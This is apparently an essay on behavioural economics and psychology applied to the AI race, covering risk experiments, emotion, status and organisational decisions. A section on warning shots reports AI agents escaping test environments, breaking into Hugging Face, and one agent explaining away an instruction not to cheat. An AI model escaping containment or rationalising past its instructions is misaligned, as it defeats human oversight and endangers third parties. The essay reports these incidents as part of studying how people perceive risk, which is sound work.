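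Participants received £2 for finishing and could earn up to £5 more from the race and an earlier task, in which they chose one of six gambles as a measure of how much risk they would accept. A hundred points were worth £2. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, of whom 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60% and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. People played Unsafe in about 56% of rounds at both risk levels, and their attitudes to risk, as measured by their choice of gamble, did not predict how they played.

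The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results. It played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant after controlling for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may not be due to the level of risk.

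Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns that they had not registered, which makes these findings more tentative:

- **The rival's last move.** Among players who had just played Safe and were roughly level, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.057$).
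- **Position in the race.** After both players had played Safe, those further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe. This was barely significant ($p=0.048$) when the regression included the player's first move, and not significant ($p=0.113$) when it didn't.
- **The first move.** Players who opened with Unsafe had about 1.3 times the odds of playing it later, but this was only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

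Of the three factors, the rival's move has the best evidence. The paper's title puts falling behind first, but the evidence on race position is too weak to support that. All these factors together explain little of the variation from round to round.

### What a maximiser would do

It is tempting to read 56% Unsafe play at a 90% maximum risk as proof that people are irrational. The incentives don't support that. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the player is Unsafe in $k$ of them and the rival in $m$, and the maximum risk is $r$. Each of the player's Unsafe moves adds 1.4 points to their round earnings, and each of the rival's takes away 0.4. A player who wins can therefore expect

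$$(109+1.4k-0.4m)\left(1-\frac{rk}{9}\right)$$

For a tie, 59 replaces 109. A loser keeps $9+1.4k-0.4m$ without any risk. Against a rival who always plays Safe, the expected points are:

| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 5 | 110 | 77 | 58 |
| 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

When the maximum risk is 90%, always playing Unsafe and never playing it are both bad strategies. A single Unsafe round breaks the tie and wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, so a player who cares only about points should play one.

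The best number of Unsafe rounds rises with the number expected from the rival. At a 90% maximum risk:

| Rival's Unsafe rounds | Best reply | Expected points | Expected points from matching the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 59 |
| 2 | 3 | 79 | 49 |
| 5 | 6 | 46 | 32 |
| 9 | 8 | 17 | 7 |

Real players didn't know the length of the race or their rival's plans, so the table is only a guide. But it shows that a player who expects a rival to play Unsafe in five rounds should play Unsafe in six. If both players act on such expectations, each can end up with far less than the 59 points they would each get if both always played Safe. In the bottom row, the best reply is to fall slightly behind on purpose, because losers keep their round earnings.

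### Which results count against the rational model

The model predicts that players will answer a rival's Unsafe move with their own, since these choices are strategic complements over most of the range. It also predicts that players will take more risk when behind, because a player half a step back will lose the prize unless they catch up. Prospect theory also predicts that people who are losing will gamble, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

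The lack of a difference between the 60% and 90% groups is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. The best replies in the second table also hold at 60%, except against a rival who plays Unsafe in nearly every round. A maximiser who expected a rival to play Unsafe moderately often would therefore have played much the same way in both groups.

Predictions that require players to anticipate each other correctly did worse. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a simplified game with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At a 90% maximum risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and then copy, so neither ever plays Unsafe. Real players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The prediction fails partly because the four strategies don't include playing Unsafe just once, late in the race.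 Against a rival who copies, one Unsafe move in round five earns about 61 points on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe, because the race may end before the rival can respond. This could explain only a little of the Unsafe play.

The researchers' evolutionary model fitted the data best when payoffs had very little influence on players' choice of strategy. At that setting, a player comparing two strategies switches to one that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This resembles a very noisy quantal response and is probably the most serious evidence against a model of exact maximisation. People moved in roughly the direction the incentives favoured, but not reliably.

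Risk attitudes also failed to predict anything, which counts against the model, though less heavily. People who maximise expected utility should apply the same utilities when choosing a gamble as when playing the game, so cautious people should have played Unsafe less often. But one choice among six gambles is a crude measure of risk attitude, and what people expected from their rivals may have mattered more than how much they disliked risk.

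In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and losing the race was a way to avoid it. In most of the race models, a catastrophe hits everyone, so falling behind protects nobody. For forecasts about AI companies, this difference is a bigger weakness than the experiment's small stakes or its anonymous players, who couldn't talk or make agreements. A better test would have one company's setback wipe out both players' earnings, because the theories make different predictions for that case. If the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no danger, Tan's model predicts that a larger shared loss will change nothing, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* predicts that enough shared danger will make the players slow down. Researchers have also had language models play the original game, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

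## Emotion: how feelings change the judgement of risk

A setback in the AI race experiment cost a player a few pounds at most, so players had little to fear. People making decisions about real AI systems may be frightened, excited or angry, and a rational-agent model can account for only some of these feelings. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the emotions people expect to feel after a choice from those they feel while making it.

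Expected-utility models can easily include emotions that people expect to feel. If an executive expects to feel guilty for years after causing a disaster, the analyst can lower the disaster's utility from −500 to −550, which reduces the expected utility of release at a 10% risk from 40 to 35. Fear felt during the decision is harder to include because it can change what someone does without changing their goals or their estimate of the odds. Many people are more afraid of flying than driving even though they know car accidents are more likely than plane crashes. An economist could treat the fear as a negative utility of flying, but predicting its size requires knowing what makes people afraid, which depends little on the odds.

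### Feelings and probabilities

The behavioural scientists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome. Loewenstein and colleagues report the results:

| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money roughly follow the odds, but those about the shock hardly do. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, expected utility implies that avoiding a 1% chance of it is worth about 10 cents. People offered 70 times as much. In other experiments, volunteers waited through a countdown to a possible shock. Their heart rate and skin conductance depended on the shock's strength but not its probability, unless that was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear comes largely from the mental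 image of an outcome, which is much the same whether the chance is 1% or 99%.

This may help explain the certainty effect in Allais's gambles. It also means that making AI safer may not reassure people much. If a developer cuts the risk of a disaster from 10% to 1%, it removes nine tenths of the expected harm, but people who can picture the disaster may be almost as worried as before, and those who can't may not worry at either level. Flood insurance is hard to sell even with heavy subsidies, yet people in one study would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

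Forecasters may be especially likely to leave such feelings out. In an experiment by Hsee and Elke Weber, students generally preferred sure gains to gambles. They expected a particular student across the room to do much the same, but expected "the average student" to be closer to neutral about risk. Hsee and Weber think people project their own feelings onto someone they can see, but find this harder with an abstraction. An analyst who reasons about "a frontier developer" could make the same mistake.

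### How liking a technology changes its apparent risk

Expected utility theory treats the probability of an outcome separately from its utility, so learning that a technology is more useful than you thought is usually no reason to think it safer. But people also quickly feel that things are good or bad, a reaction that Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, call affect. If people rely on that feeling to judge both risks and benefits, anything that makes them like a technology more will also make it seem safer.

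Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested how feelings change judgements of risk and benefit among more than 200 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read short texts that covered only the risks or only the benefits, and rated everything again. After students read about nuclear power's good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not cover benefits.

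Individual students were less predictable than these averages. The texts moved the target rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the change, in points on the ten-point scale, in the rating that each text did not cover.

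| Message of the text | Other rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four results match the original theory, but the low-benefit text didn't raise judged risk as the theory predicts. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the link, since readers may have inferred one judgement from the other. Another experiment by Finucane and colleagues gives some support to the emotional explanation. In it, 28 Australian students had only about five seconds for each rating, which left little time to reason. The average correlation between their risk and benefit ratings of a technology was −0.37, compared with −0.12 among 26 other students who had no time limit.

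Whatever its cause, the link can reverse a forecast. The company that counts the whole loss of 500 and puts the risk of disaster at 15% values release at 10 and delay at 30, so it delays. If a new market raises the value of a successful release from 100 to 110, release is worth 18.5, which is still less than delay. But if excitement about the market also lowers the company's risk estimate to 12%, release is worth 0.88 × 110 − 0.12 × 500 = 36.8, so the company releases. The lower risk estimate alone wouldn't have changed the decision, because release would then be worth 28. An analyst who raises the prize in a race model without lowering the perceived risk could therefore fail to predict a decision to race.

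### Dread, unfamiliarity and the number of victims

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied which qualities make a hazard seem risky, and found that most fall into two groups, dread and unknown risk. Dread covers how frightening, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic a hazard seems. Unknown risk covers whether it is new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. These qualities matter even after accounting for probabilities and outcomes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which adding dread to a model based on those two factors made it better at explaining how risky people found various hazards, including financial investments.

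AI seems likely to score high on both. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of American adults, describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but as a premise and not a finding. A system's appearance may matter too. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes earlier research on banking in which perceived risk changed as the look became more human, but didn't steadily rise or fall. A calculation of expected losses would not normally include appearance.

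A rational agent would consider the number of victims, but people guided by their feelings often don't. In the best-known demonstration, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Researchers call this scope insensitivity or scope neglect. Many other surveys have found that people will pay more to protect more, so the effect isn't universal.

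The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that human extinction produces an even stranger reaction. He wrote that people who would never hurt a child hear about it and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. This was a personal observation, not a measurement. A rational-agent model would also predict some indifference to scale in a selfish person, who loses their own life whether a million other people die or eight billion.

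### Fear and anger

People who are upset about AI may not all become more cautious. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and avoided risks, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. They attribute the difference to fearful people feeling uncertain and helpless, while angry people feel certain and in control. If they are right, an AI accident that people blame on a reckless company could affect their judgement of risk differently from one that nobody can explain.

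The evidence on fear is fairly good, but the effect is small. In *The influence of fear on risk taking*, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in caution between people. The average was only 0.15 in experiments that set out to frighten people. The results also varied widely, and Wake and colleagues could not explain much of the variation.

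The effect of anger is less clear. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 Americans and found partial support for the original findings. In a draft with the detailed results, they report that, after adjusting for fear and happiness, angrier people preferred riskier options and were more optimistic overall. Without that adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic. Even with it, they were more pessimistic about bad events, and fear had no clear link to risky choices.

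Lu and colleagues measured people's usual temperament and did not repeat the study that made people angry or afraid, so the causal claim still depends on that original study. There is little evidence to support a forecast that angry voters will tolerate more AI risk than frightened ones, especially as an AI disaster is a bad event.

### People who state high risks calmly

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, while stressing the 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast his estimate with the standard of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure in fifty years. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask why people who believe numbers like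 Amodei's keep building AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares call Amodei's remark a radical case of scope neglect. They may be right, but the remark is weak evidence for it, because showing scope neglect requires comparing someone's reactions to disasters of different sizes. They also blame over-optimism and a culture in which large risk estimates have become normal. Their most interesting suggestion, which they present as a guess, is that many builders accept the argument without feeling it. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ. Someone may say that AI could end the world because it sounds visionary, without having pictured their own friends dead.

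Research on brain damage shows that people can understand a risk and still fail to avoid it. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid more per card but lost money on average because of occasional large losses. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex reportedly understood the game and badly wanted to win, but they returned to the bad decks sooner after a loss than other players did and often went bankrupt. Unlike other players, they showed no change in skin conductance before drawing from a risky deck. Executives with healthy brains are a very different case, though, and a lack of fear isn't always harmful. If the risky decks had been the better bet, the patients would have done better than everyone else.

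Davies and Roy-Stang suggest a simpler possibility in a 2025 review that applies research on bias to AI safety. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember a human extinction, so they may underestimate the risk of one. The review draws on general psychology and has no new data on AI developers.

Calm builders may also have weighed the benefits against the risks and sincerely concluded that the benefits are larger. If building nothing has a value of zero, a 25% risk of disaster is acceptable to anyone who thinks success would be more than a third as good as disaster would be bad. They should still prefer to wait if waiting would make the technology much safer. Some builders may also see extinction as less of a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the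 final form of intelligent life.

Others may believe that their own work changes little. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". If the risk is 25% without his company and 25.5% with it, he might weigh only the half a percentage point that his company adds. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is part of the explanation, but doubt that it is the main part.

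A builder's tone of voice can't settle which explanation is right, but their reactions to events might:

| Why the builder carries on | Vivid event, no new facts | Dry evidence of higher risk | Rivals credibly stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't feel the danger | Slows down | Little change | Little change |
| Thinks the benefits are larger | Little change | Slows down | Little change |
| Thinks their own work adds little risk | Little change | Little change | Slows down |

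Most builders probably have more than one reason, so real reactions would be less tidy.

### New information or new weight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He seems to have started to feel a danger that he already knew about, though he was describing a security breach rather than the end of the world, and he may also have learned something new from it.

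If a company delays a release after an incident, the delay doesn't show whether the incident raised the company's estimate of the risk or made the disaster feel worse to its executives. The company that counts the whole loss of 500 would release at a 10% risk, but delay if an incident raised its estimate to 15%. It would also delay if its estimate stayed at 10% but the disaster now felt to the executives like a loss of 700, because release would then be worth 90 − 70 = 20, less than the 30 for delay.

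First-person reports tend to mix the effects of vividness and new evidence. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an organisation focused on AI safety and who, in 2022, found the arguments for extreme risk intellectually convincing but not very real. The writer credits the vividness of the July incident with removing a belief that had served as an emotional buffer. But the post also lists new facts, such as an agent that explained away an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. The writer had scoffed at the idea that an AI would decide to escape during a test, so the incident was also strong evidence against something they believed. One commenter reports a similar change after reading a technical assessment of Anthropic, without any dramatic incident.

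*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that little about the July incident was new. In April, Anthropic had disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages. The essay suggests that the July incident got attention because it was a good story and because the companies stressed its importance. It does note in a footnote that OpenAI's model did something new by developing an attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

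These explanations don't require much emotion. A company's admission about its own system is stronger evidence than a critic's warning, because the company has a reason to play the problem down. A fact in a 244-page document is also new to everyone who hasn't read it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from unrestrained AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less, as one would expect if the talk worked by informing people. People whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence in them, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. But a frightening talk could also raise both estimates and confidence, and people who have thought about extinction for years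 may have changed their estimates less because they had got used to the fear.

Research on insurance offers a better test. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. Loewenstein and colleagues report that this remains true after allowing for how likely people think another disaster is. If experience affected purchases only by changing people's estimates of the odds, the difference should have disappeared. The test isn't perfect, because people give only rough probabilities and may also learn from a flood how bad floods are.

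A researcher could do the same with AI by recording employees' risk estimates and their willingness to delay a release before and after an incident. The most useful employees to study would be those who already knew the relevant facts. If they became more cautious while their estimates of the odds and the damage stayed the same, the incident probably changed how much weight they gave to facts they already knew. An experiment could go further by randomly assigning people to receive the same facts in a dry or a vivid form, and checking that both groups understood them.

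Measuring how far the caution spreads and how long it lasts would also help. Evidence that agents can escape from a test should make people more careful about testing, but it gives them little reason to worry about AI in medical imaging, for example. Feelings affect judgements of risk more broadly. In one study, people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of death from several causes, including floods and disease. Fear may also fade within months, while someone who has learned that agents can escape should still take that into account a year later.

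If fear does drive the response, it may not improve every kind of safety. Researchers once showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film cut down on smoking more than the others, but were less willing to have a chest X-ray. A frightened developer might likewise slow its riskiest work but be less willing to run tests that could reveal more bad news.

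## Status: competing for rank and reputation

If a developer delays its new AI model out of fear, a rival may become the industry's leader. The developer's executives would then lose some status, which can hurt even if the company loses no money. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals.

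Status often comes with power, money and self-esteem, but it differs from all of them:

- Power is control over resources or punishments. People defer to a powerful person because they have to, and to a high-status person because they want to. A boss who got the job through family connections may have plenty of power and no respect.
- Money earns status only for someone who has more of it than the people nearby, and in some groups not even then. In a university research group described in 1954, members' status depended mainly on technical skill and had no link to their income.
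- Self-esteem is a person's opinion of themselves. A breakthrough that nobody hears about can raise it, but can't raise status, which depends on what other people think.

A forecaster therefore needs to know whose respect an actor wants. An AI researcher may care most about other researchers, while a chief executive may care more about investors or heads of government. Anderson and colleagues add that people give status to those who seem willing to use their abilities to help others. A developer could therefore also gain status by being careful, if its audience values caution and can see it.

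### Why rank changes the forecast

Only one of two companies can be ahead, even if both get richer, so adding a payoff for rank to a race model can reverse its prediction. In the earlier game between two developers, holding back was the better choice whatever the rival did, because a disaster would reduce each developer's payoff by 1,000. Suppose each developer also values being ahead at $R$, being behind at $-R$, and a tie at 0. It gets the payoff for being ahead as soon as it takes the lead, so a later disaster doesn't cancel that payoff.

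| Value of rank $R$ | Rival holds back: race / hold back | Rival races: race / hold back | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 / 50 | −107.5 / −100 | Both hold back |
| 30 | 20 / 50 | −107.5 / −130 | Both race or both hold back |
| 70 | 60 / 50 | −107.5 / −170 | Both race |

Once $R$ passes 7.5, a developer would rather race than let a racing rival get ahead. Once $R$ passes 60, the developer races even against a rival that holds back. Both developers then race and tie, so neither gains a lead, and each gets −107.5 instead of the 50 it would get if both held back.

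Rank also affects which agreements developers would accept. A leading developer that cares about rank might agree to a slowdown that preserves the order but refuse one that lets others catch up, even if they paid it for the lost profits. A follower might have the opposite preference. Nobody has measured $R$ for an AI executive, so the example can't establish that status drives the AI race. But an analyst who leaves rank out could confidently but wrongly predict restraint.

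### Do people want status for itself?

Anderson and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental, meaning that people don't want status only for the money or friendship it brings. They found that the desire met all four of their criteria: having status affects long-term well-being, people pursue it in many ways, its effects don't depend on other motives such as the need to belong, and it matters across cultures and personalities.

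In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status were on average about 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. Other results suggest that status affects happiness, though happy people may also be easier to respect. When business students left their classmates for new jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their status. Volunteers who imagined meeting someone with little influence or respect from others felt higher in status and reported greater well-being than those who imagined meeting someone with a lot of both.

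The broadest evidence comes from Louis Tay and Ed Diener, who studied more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. Feeling respected predicted people's long-term positive and negative feelings better than having any other need in the study met. However, the measure of respect also asked whether people felt proud of something, which is closer to self-esteem.

Respect differs from rank too, since everyone in a group could respect everyone else. *Striving for superiority* addresses this distinction with an experiment on 226 people, who felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had equal status. That supports the zero-sum payoff in the table, but it doesn't show that people would accept a risk of disaster to stay ahead.

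### Confidence as a route to status

People can gain status by looking certain. In 2012, Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy found that very confident people gained higher status whether or not their ability justified the confidence. In one of their studies, business students picked out the historical names and events they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Students who claimed to recognise more of the invented items had higher status in their project teams by the end of term.

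Those groups had little chance to learn how able anyone was. In a follow-up, *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, the researchers let groups see members' actual ability, and the groups still viewed the overconfident members positively. If companies treat people the same way, they may promote executives who sound sure of themselves and not correct them afterwards. Risk-taking could have a similar effect, because overconfident managers who gamble and win get promoted, while the losers get fired.

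Senior executives are too sure of their forecasts. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 predictions of the American stock market's return over the next year, mostly from chief financial officers. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36.3% of the ranges did. Their ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the equivalent range of actual returns was 42.2 points. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects. Their companies invested and borrowed more, although Ben-David and colleagues couldn't show that overconfidence was the cause.

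Experience helped executives less than one might expect. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, found that the share of executives' forecast ranges that contained the actual return fell to 24.0% in surveys after mid-2011. They widened their next range by about 3 percentage points after their first miss, but by their ninth miss they didn't widen it at all. Their average forecast return of 5.0% matched the actual average, so the executives were too certain but not too optimistic.

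Excessive certainty matters even when the best guess is right, because it makes further testing look pointless. At a 10% risk, the company that counts the whole loss of 500 would release, since releasing is worth 40 and delaying is worth 30. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and a test could reveal which. The company would release after a good result, which is worth 100, and delay after a bad one, which is worth 30, so testing raises its expected utility from 40 to 65. An executive who is sure that the risk is between 9% and 11% would release regardless of the result, and so would see no value in testing.

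### Too many competitors

Overconfidence might also explain why so many companies join a race that few can win. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Arnold Cooper and colleagues, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% rated the chances of other businesses like theirs that highly.

The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this idea in 1999. Each player had $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of entrants. If there was room for four, the top four entrants won $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant lost $10. With nine entrants, the gains and losses cancelled out. Players entered more often when their rank depended on their skill at puzzles or a trivia quiz than when it was random. The effect was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seemed to forget that the other volunteers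 also thought themselves skilled.

Later experiments make this result look fragile. Camerer and Lovallo used only men in six of their eight sessions. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of extra entry when skill mattered. People who had volunteered for a test of skill actually entered less often. In a second experiment, where rank depended on adding numbers, they found no effect of skill or volunteering.

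In an experiment by Don Moore and colleagues, which Collins describes in *Overconfidence*, too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered those that looked hard. Building frontier AI looks very hard, so this result would predict too few developers. Grieco and Hogarth suggest instead that excess entry occurs because people like bets with unknown odds when they feel competent in the subject, the reverse of the usual preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urns. Their experiment supported this explanation, with no role for overconfidence.

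A high failure rate does not prove that founders misjudged their chances. A founder with a 5% chance of winning may still be rational to enter if the prize is more than twenty times the cost. To show overconfidence, an analyst needs the founder's estimate of the odds, recorded before the result.

### Why states built nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons raised a similar question about motives. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) compared three explanations. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to protect itself from foreign threats. In the domestic politics model, some officials, scientists or politicians promote the bomb because the programme benefits them. Status fits mainly in the norms model, in which a state builds or gives up the bomb because of what that choice symbolises about its modernity and identity.

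The security model is closest to the usual race model of AI, but Sagan thought it left too much unexplained. Arms Control Wonk (2011) gives his examples of Ukraine and Egypt, which were in dangerous regions but stopped seeking nuclear weapons or never sought them. Sagan also argued that the way nuclear weapons affected a state's standing had changed. In the 1960s, France could present its weapons as proof that it was still a great power, but in the 1990s Ukraine could gain international standing by giving up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. The desire for status could therefore encourage states to build nuclear weapons or to forgo them, depending on what other states admired.

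Critics doubt that prestige can replace security as an explanation. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues that security concerns themselves shape domestic politics and norms. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) finds all three motives in both France, usually explained by prestige, and Pakistan, usually explained by security. It argues that a state needs all three to acquire the bomb. If the same were true of AI, removing the prestige of being first could stop a race even if the developers still feared one another. But the argument rests on four countries whose choices were already known, which makes it easy to find a missing motive wherever a state held back.

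### What OpenAI's founders said

In June 2025, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started a rival company, argued that AI was coming with or without him and also gave a personal reason for joining the race. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as saying that one could be "a spectator or a participant" and that he would rather be a participant. He added that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. These remarks suggest curiosity and a wish to be involved. They are weak evidence of a desire for rank, because someone can want to take part without wanting to come first.

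In a May 2015 email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Yudkowsky and Soares object that AI researchers now justify their work by pointing to China, which isn't the reason they gave when OpenAI began. But Altman was already making the same argument about Google. The fear may have been sincere and the threat changed, or the founders may have wanted to build AI anyway and would have cited any rival to justify it.

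An email from September 2017 is better evidence of status-seeking. OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman were negotiating with Musk and Altman over who would run a planned for-profit company. They wrote that Musk had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had also said he hated the job. They told Altman they didn't understand why the title mattered so much to him, and asked whether advanced AI was really his main motivation.

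If Sutskever and Brockman's account is right, Musk wanted visible rank as well as control. But a title can also make control easier, and they were describing other people's motives in the middle of a dispute. The trial didn't settle the matter, because in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never decided his main accusations (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers also used status to explain the lawsuit. They called it "a case of sour grapes" (Semafor, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*) and suggested that Musk sued only because ChatGPT had succeeded without him, but it was in their client's interest to discredit him.

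### Status in the debate about AI

People can also gain or lose status through what they say about AI risk. Before OpenAI's founding, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that joking about the danger made a speaker look visionary and unworried, while ignoring it completely might have made him look stupid to some friends. They recall that in 2015 someone who said seriously that AI would probably end the world, and that this was unacceptable, mostly got puzzled looks.

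Their guess is plausible, but critics of AI companies have audiences too, and a frightening forecast can win respect among people who already share it. Among voters, loyalty to a political party may have a similar effect. An analyst should therefore be careful about using an executive's public risk estimate directly in an expected-utility calculation. An estimate is more informative if the executive also uses it in private planning, or if it would embarrass the executive in front of the audience.

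### What each explanation rules out

Status is as easy to add to a failed forecast as any other motive, so it is useful only if it excludes some behaviour. The same goes for its rivals:

| Explanation | What should not happen |
|---|---|
| Money | A developer spends heavily on a lead that brings no extra customers or investment |
| Fear of a worse winner | A developer races as hard against a rival it trusts as against one it fears |
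| Status | A developer cares as much about an advance that nobody will hear of as about one that will impress its peers |
| Overconfidence | Executives' forecasts come true about as often as they expect |

The status test needs care because a secret advance usually earns less money as well as less admiration. A fairer test would use an honour with almost no commercial value, such as first place in a scientific contest that customers ignore. Before the results come out, the analyst could predict that a company that narrowly loses first place will move staff or computing power to win it back, but one that slips from eighth to ninth will not. If both react the same way, the analyst has no reason to set $R$ above zero.

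## Decisions under pressure in organisations

A forecast that a company will move staff to win back first place treats the company as a single person with a single goal. But people in a company want different things, see different information and control different parts of the work. The same is true of governments. The best-known study of the problem, Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), explained a single American decision in three ways.

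### Three accounts of one blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy gathered about fifteen advisers, a group called the ExCom, and they debated for a week, mainly about whether to bomb the missiles. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island instead.

Allison's Model I explains the American response to the Cuban missile crisis by treating the United States as a single rational actor. President Kennedy's advisory group, the ExCom, considered six kinds of response, from doing nothing to invading. Bombing would kill Russians and might provoke an attack on Berlin, while a diplomatic protest would give the Soviet Union time to finish the missiles. A blockade showed resolve, used American naval strength close to home and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. An analyst can reach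 this explanation without knowing which advisers took part in the discussions.

Model II explains decisions by organisations' routines. Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on only the missiles in Cuba. The Air Force already had plans for attacking Cuba, and it proposed about 500 sorties. It had ruled out a small strike because its standard label for the missiles was "mobile". In the second week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days, and the surgical strike became an option again. By then Kennedy had already chosen the blockade, partly because the label had removed the option he preferred.

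Model III explains the choice as the result of bargaining among officials. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, first argued that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. When he saw that President Kennedy wanted strong action, he backed the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen sided with them. The president trusted these three more than the people who wanted to bomb.

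The accounts are compatible, but they differ on what might have led to an air strike:

| Account | Why the blockade won | What might have produced an air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | It carried less risk of war | A smaller risk of Soviet retaliation |
| Routines | The Air Force offered only a massive attack | An accurate estimate for a small strike |
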